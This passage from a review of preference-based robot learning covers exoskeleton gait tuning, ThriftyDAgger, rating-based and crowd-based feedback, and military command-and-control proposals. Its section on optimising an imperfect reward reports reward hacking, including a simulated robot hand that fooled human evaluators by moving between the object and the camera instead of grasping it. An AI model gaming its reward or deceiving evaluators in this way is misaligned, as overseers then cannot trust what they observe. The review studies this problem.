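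In the maps, all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but their preferences for step length and duration differed. Pelvis roll and step duration most influenced the estimated utilities of the two more experienced users, while pelvis pitch most influenced the newcomer's. Experience might explain this difference, but three people are too few to distinguish its effect from personal taste. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were noisy and that firm conclusions would require larger studies that include people with complete leg paralysis.

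### Trials with paraplegic users

Tucker's thesis describes later trials with two such people. One had used Atalante for more than 300 hours, the other for fewer than 30. Their gaits came from a library certified for clinical use in Europe, with settings for step length, steps per minute, and how far forward or back the centre of mass was. They took a break every 20 minutes to avoid pressure sores.

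In the first session, each person did 15 trials with ROIAL, which produced similar maps for both. In the second, LineCoSpar continued from these results for 15 trials with one person and 25 with the other. It settled on 74 steps per minute for one and 80 for the other. The thesis gives the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm but presumably means metres.

Each person then tried their predicted best gait once, without being told what it was, and both labelled it "good". This shows the procedure is workable for the people Atalante is meant for, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm found their best gaits. Each person was tested only once, with no other gait for comparison, and the sessions ended when the operator felt the algorithm had found a good enough gait.

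In another experiment in the thesis, one able-bodied person used the algorithms to tune how Atalante turns. After 100 trials, the turning angle and step timing were close to those an expert had found in about two months of manual tuning. The step heights were 5 cm instead of the expert's zero, but the expert judged the two turns comparable. The algorithms could be useful for saving this much of an expert's time, even if their result is no better.

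### Later exoskeleton research

Tucker, Li and colleagues released the algorithms in an open-source toolbox, *POLAR* (2022), which lets a user choose between finding a preferred behaviour and mapping preferences. Li notes in another doctoral thesis, *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (2026), that suggestions can be less reliable than comparisons because a change that sounds good may feel worse once the person walks with it. Li also describes a version of LineCoSpar that uses ROIAL's threshold to steer away from unsafe behaviour. Tucker's thesis includes tests of this version on a four-legged robot that had to pass between obstacles.

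Other groups have applied similar methods to devices that assist people who can walk. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) cites the Atalante studies' use of dueling bandits and coactive learning as earlier work on capturing users' preferences. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used the same kind of Gaussian process model as CoSpar to tune six settings of a hip exoskeleton. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated utility and picks the option with the highest total, rather than using posterior sampling. It does this twice per round, with a larger bonus for one of the two picks.

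Liu and colleagues' model reached 90.7% accuracy in validation after 20 rounds. They present the number of settings as an advance. Their table of earlier preference-based methods lists none with more than four settings, but it leaves out LineCoSpar. Walking with the chosen settings took about 15% less energy than walking without assistance. Energy use is informative here because the wearers do much of the work themselves, unlike in Atalante. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from personal tuning, since a standard setting might have saved energy too.

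*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) combines ratings with comparisons, as ROIAL does, in a study of ankle and elbow exoskeletons with nine healthy adults. Participants rated each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. If someone preferred a setting they had rated lower, they had to repeat the latest rating and comparison until the two agreed. This makes the data consistent, but it could also hide real uncertainty about what the person wants. At each walking speed in the ankle study, the researchers collected 101 ratings and 100 comparisons, several times as many as in any of the Atalante walking trials.

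## 2021 onwards: Takeovers, ratings and crowds

In the exoskeleton studies, one wearer at a time compared gaits, labelled them or suggested changes. From 2021, first at Berkeley and then at the Army Research Laboratory, Novoseller co-wrote papers in which people take over a robot's controls, rate individual video clips or give comparisons as part of a crowd.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the difficulties of training AI on human judgments. They describe a trade-off between how informative feedback is and how easy it is to give. Comparisons are easy to give but don't show how strong a preference is. Corrections carry more information but take effort and depend on the person's skill. Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, who wrote ROIAL with Novoseller, also co-wrote this survey. Novoseller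 did not, but one of her later papers cites it.

### Takeovers

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person's demonstrations. A small error can take a robot into a state that no demonstration covered. If a person takes over at that point, the robot gets an example of how to recover, but somebody has to notice that it needs help. In HG-DAgger, an earlier method, the person watches the robot constantly and decides when to step in, which is impractical with several robots.

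With SafeDAgger, another earlier method, the robot requests a takeover when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. This interrupts the person often. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) cut the number of switches between robot and human control by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks.

The group's next algorithm used a different test for when to request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that a difference between two actions matters little while a gripper moves through free space, but a lot while it grasps something. The algorithm requests a takeover if the current state is too unfamiliar or the robot is too likely to fail.

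The algorithm measures novelty by training several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's data. The copies mostly agree in familiar states, so a large spread in their actions indicates an unfamiliar state.

The risk of failure is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The algorithm trains Q towards this target:

target = 1 if the task has succeeded, otherwise γ × Q at the next step

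The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a later success counts for a little less. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the goal to the states that usually lead to it. In one test task, the robot must thread a ring over a cylinder, and the ring can get wedged against the cylinder's side. The robot may have been in this state many times, so the novelty test could miss it, but Q will be low.

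The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of time steps. For both the novelty and risk tests, the algorithm then sets a threshold that only 1% of the robot's past states exceed. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, each close to the budget but together nearly double it.

The robot takes control back once its action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for its past states. This risk threshold is much stricter than the one for requesting help, so control doesn't switch back and forth at every small change in risk.

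Hoque and colleagues first trained each method on 30 demonstrations of the ring task. Training then continued for 10,000 time steps with takeovers, except for plain imitation, which received extra demonstration data instead. The last two columns are averages over successful training attempts.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
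| Plain imitation | 24 of 100 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered ThriftyDAgger's success rate without human help to 49 of 100, so both tests contributed. But some of its advantage over the other methods may come from having more human actions to train on.

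ThriftyDAgger reduces the number of takeovers more than the number of human actions. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as the number of takeovers multiplied by a weight for each switch, plus the number of human actions. By the table's figures, this burden is lower for ThriftyDAgger than for SafeDAgger only if the weight is more than about 8 time steps, and lower than for LazyDAgger only if it is more than about 52, in attempts that last at most 175 time steps.

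A user study tested whether fewer interruptions help in practice. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in 350 time steps, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 20.9 with LazyDAgger, the next best. With HG-DAgger they had to watch the robots and couldn't play. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest human actions this time, 179, while the others needed between 198 and 234. The study is better evidence than the table because it includes what people could do with the attention they saved.

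The group also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, too small a difference to show which method is better. With human help, it succeeded every time under both methods. It never succeeded when trained by plain imitation.

ThriftyDAgger has some weaknesses as a form of oversight. Its risk estimate depends on a success test that the designer has to supply. The test can check whether the ring is on the cylinder, but not whether the person liked how it got there. The copies of the policy could also agree on a wrong action. And the thresholds are relative, so a budget of 1% flags roughly the worst 1% of states by each measure, even if a fifth of all states are dangerous.

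Demonstrations can also replace comparisons. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to chop trees in the video game Minecraft, using preferences inferred from human demonstrations and the agent's behaviour. The agent matched people's highest log count per episode, but its learning was not yet stable.

### Ratings

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a person sees one clip at a time and, as with ROIAL's labels, puts it in a class such as "bad", "ok" or "good".

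A neural network predicts a reward for each step, and the algorithm adds these up over the clip. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose someone has rated three clips "bad", five "ok" and two "good". The algorithm sorts the ten clips by predicted total and places one boundary between the third and fourth, and another between the eighth and ninth. The boundaries therefore adjust to strict and lenient raters.

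The model assigns each class a probability proportional to

exp(−k(R − B₁)(R − B₂))

where R is the clip's rescaled total, B₁ and B₂ are the class's lower and upper boundaries, and k reflects how consistent the ratings are. The probability is highest when R is midway between the boundaries. With only two classes and a boundary B between them, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

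This is the same logistic link function, with the boundary replacing the second clip, so a rating in effect compares the clip with the person's own standard. With k = 10, B = 0.5 and R = 0.8, the model gives "good" a 95% probability. If the person answers "bad", training lowers the clip's predicted reward relative to other clips.

White and colleagues tested this with 20 people who had no experience of the simulated robots. Seven taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught a swimming robot to move forward, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They gave about 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons. A comparison involves two clips, so they watched more clips per minute when comparing. But the study used only two rating classes, so a rating or a comparison carried at most one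 bit, and people gave more ratings in the same time.

Ratings performed better than comparisons for the swimmer and about equally well for the cheetah, where one person's ratings produced a very poor policy. White and colleagues also show results for the three most successful participants in each task, and ratings did consistently better among them. This is weaker evidence, because selecting people by their results can hide a method's failures. Both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the best backflip learned from ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

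In questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

One author also did both tasks as an expert, and ratings beat comparisons each time. These were single runs by someone who knew which method was new, so they add little evidence. In another test, an author rated the cheetah's clips on different scales, and those with three to seven classes worked better than those with two or eight. The user study doesn't show whether ordinary users would also benefit from a finer scale.

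Having only two rating classes also does little about the problem of intensity that Casper and colleagues raise, because "good" covers both barely acceptable and excellent clips. White and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can't separate clips in the same class, and suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons. ROIAL had already combined ratings and comparisons for gaits.

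The classes can also be very uneven. If 95% of clips are "bad", a two-class rating gives only about 0.29 bits of information on average. Fourteen ratings a minute then give about 4 bits, while 8.7 comparisons a minute could still give up to 8.7 bits, because they can also rank the bad clips against each other.

Casper and colleagues also warn that people calibrate ratings poorly. White and colleagues recognise that a rater's standards may change as they tire, but leave this to future work. The boundaries come from all the ratings together, so the model cannot represent a person who becomes stricter halfway through.

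Later work has done more to improve the algorithm than to address these problems. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated raters and found that the method is sensitive to its settings. With two classes, changing one component of the neural network raised the cheetah's reward from 130 to almost 300. The user study had borrowed its settings from earlier work on comparisons, so it may have underestimated how well ratings work. But performance also varied with the simulated rater's threshold for "good", which will differ between real people. Rose and colleagues list tests with people and protection against mislabelled clips as open problems.

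*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses the ratings to push the policy away from behaviour in low-rated clips, most strongly for the lowest class. Average reward rose in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% for a four-legged robot, may be a copying error, since the mean and standard error behind it are identical to those given for a different robot. Wu and colleagues still consider differences in people's standards a limitation and propose collecting ratings from a crowd.

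### Crowds

Training on human feedback usually treats everyone's answers as if they came from one person. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. A system that treats all this disagreement as noise will favor the majority's preferences.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) has several people compare the same pairs of clips, then uses patterns in their disagreement to estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any correct answers. This works because people who make independent mistakes agree with each other more often if they are more accurate.

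Suppose three people have error rates of 5%, 35% and 35%, and each vote is +1 for the first clip or −1 for the second. Subtracting twice the error rate from 1 gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. If the correct answers are evenly split and mistakes are independent, the covariance of two people's votes is the product of their numbers. It is 0.27 between the accurate person and either of the others, and 0.09 between the other two. The algorithm works in reverse, estimating the weights from the covariances by computing the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the set of weights that best reproduces the pattern. The crowd's answer is then

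sign(sum of weight × vote)

If the accurate person votes +1 and the others vote −1, the sum is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer is +1. A majority vote would give −1. With these error rates, +1 is correct about 85% of the time.

The covariances would be the same if everyone's votes were reversed, so they can't show which side is right. Chhan and colleagues therefore have to assume that most of the crowd judges by the same underlying reward function.

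They simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. It helped most when people's reliability varied widely. They then trained simulated robots on three tasks. The weighted vote produced better policies in all three with a crowd where they expected it to improve accuracy by about 4 points, but the benefit was small with a crowd where they expected little improvement.

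The weights can also reveal people whose goals differ from the majority's. In one test, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. The two groups' weights separated at about zero, with the minority's on the negative side. A negative weight reverses a person's vote, so the minority's votes for a clip counted against it. Reversing votes is useful against saboteurs but harms people with a different legitimate goal, unless the system treats them as a separate group.

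Chhan and colleagues tried such a separation with 150 simulated people, of whom 110 wanted forward movement and 40 wanted height. A clustering method separated the groups fairly reliably from the weights alone. A weighted vote within each group then gave answers that were almost always correct for that group's goal. The researchers did not train a policy for each group.

The algorithm separated the two groups when it used clips from early in the robot's training. Later, the robot could move forward and jump high at the same time, so both groups preferred the same clips and the algorithm found only one group. It can therefore detect a minority only when the groups disagree about the behaviours shown, and groups that agree on those could still disagree about behaviours that nobody has seen.

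Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and that no aggregation method can align one system with groups whose views conflict. Crowd-PrefRL can help find such a conflict but doesn't resolve it. Chhan and colleagues mention separate rewards for each group or a compromise between them, without choosing. Separate rewards would suit an exoskeleton better than a system whose behaviour affects everyone at once, because an exoskeleton can walk differently for each wearer.

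The method also needs a lot of feedback, because everyone has to answer every question. A crowd of 15 gives 15 answers for each training label. The 2025 revision still lists sparser feedback and tests with real people as future work.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

More accurate labels don't remove the risk of reward hacking. Casper and colleagues call it a fundamental problem because a learned reward is always imperfect. In the rating study, people gave feedback for 30 minutes. Training then continued without them, up to 4 million time steps, so nobody was there to correct a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward.

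A policy can also exploit flaws in people's judgment. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the viewer instead. The human evaluators couldn't distinguish this from grasping. A crowd would not necessarily help. If everyone sees the same misleading view, their mistakes are no longer independent, and Crowd-PrefRL could give more weight to people who make the same mistake.

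Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) partly address errors in the reward in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Their system learns to predict the effects of a robot's actions and shows people behaviours it has planned but not carried out, so people can correct some errors without a physical trial.

Novoseller also co-wrote two papers on military command and control that make proposals but report no experiments. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partnership in which AI generates plans while people guide it, correct the plans and make the final selection. It rejects both replacing staff with AI and using AI only as an aid. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) calls for research on weighting people's feedback by expertise,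 passing on critical information that comes from a minority of people, and helping people trust AI neither too much nor too little.

McDowell and colleagues expect the most capable AI to be more like an "alien" intelligence than an animal one, which would make it hard for people to understand the AI and harder for them to choose well between its plans. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, a later paper that Novoseller did not co-author, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) adopt the principle that pressing a button because a computer advises it, without understanding the situation, is not meaningful human control.
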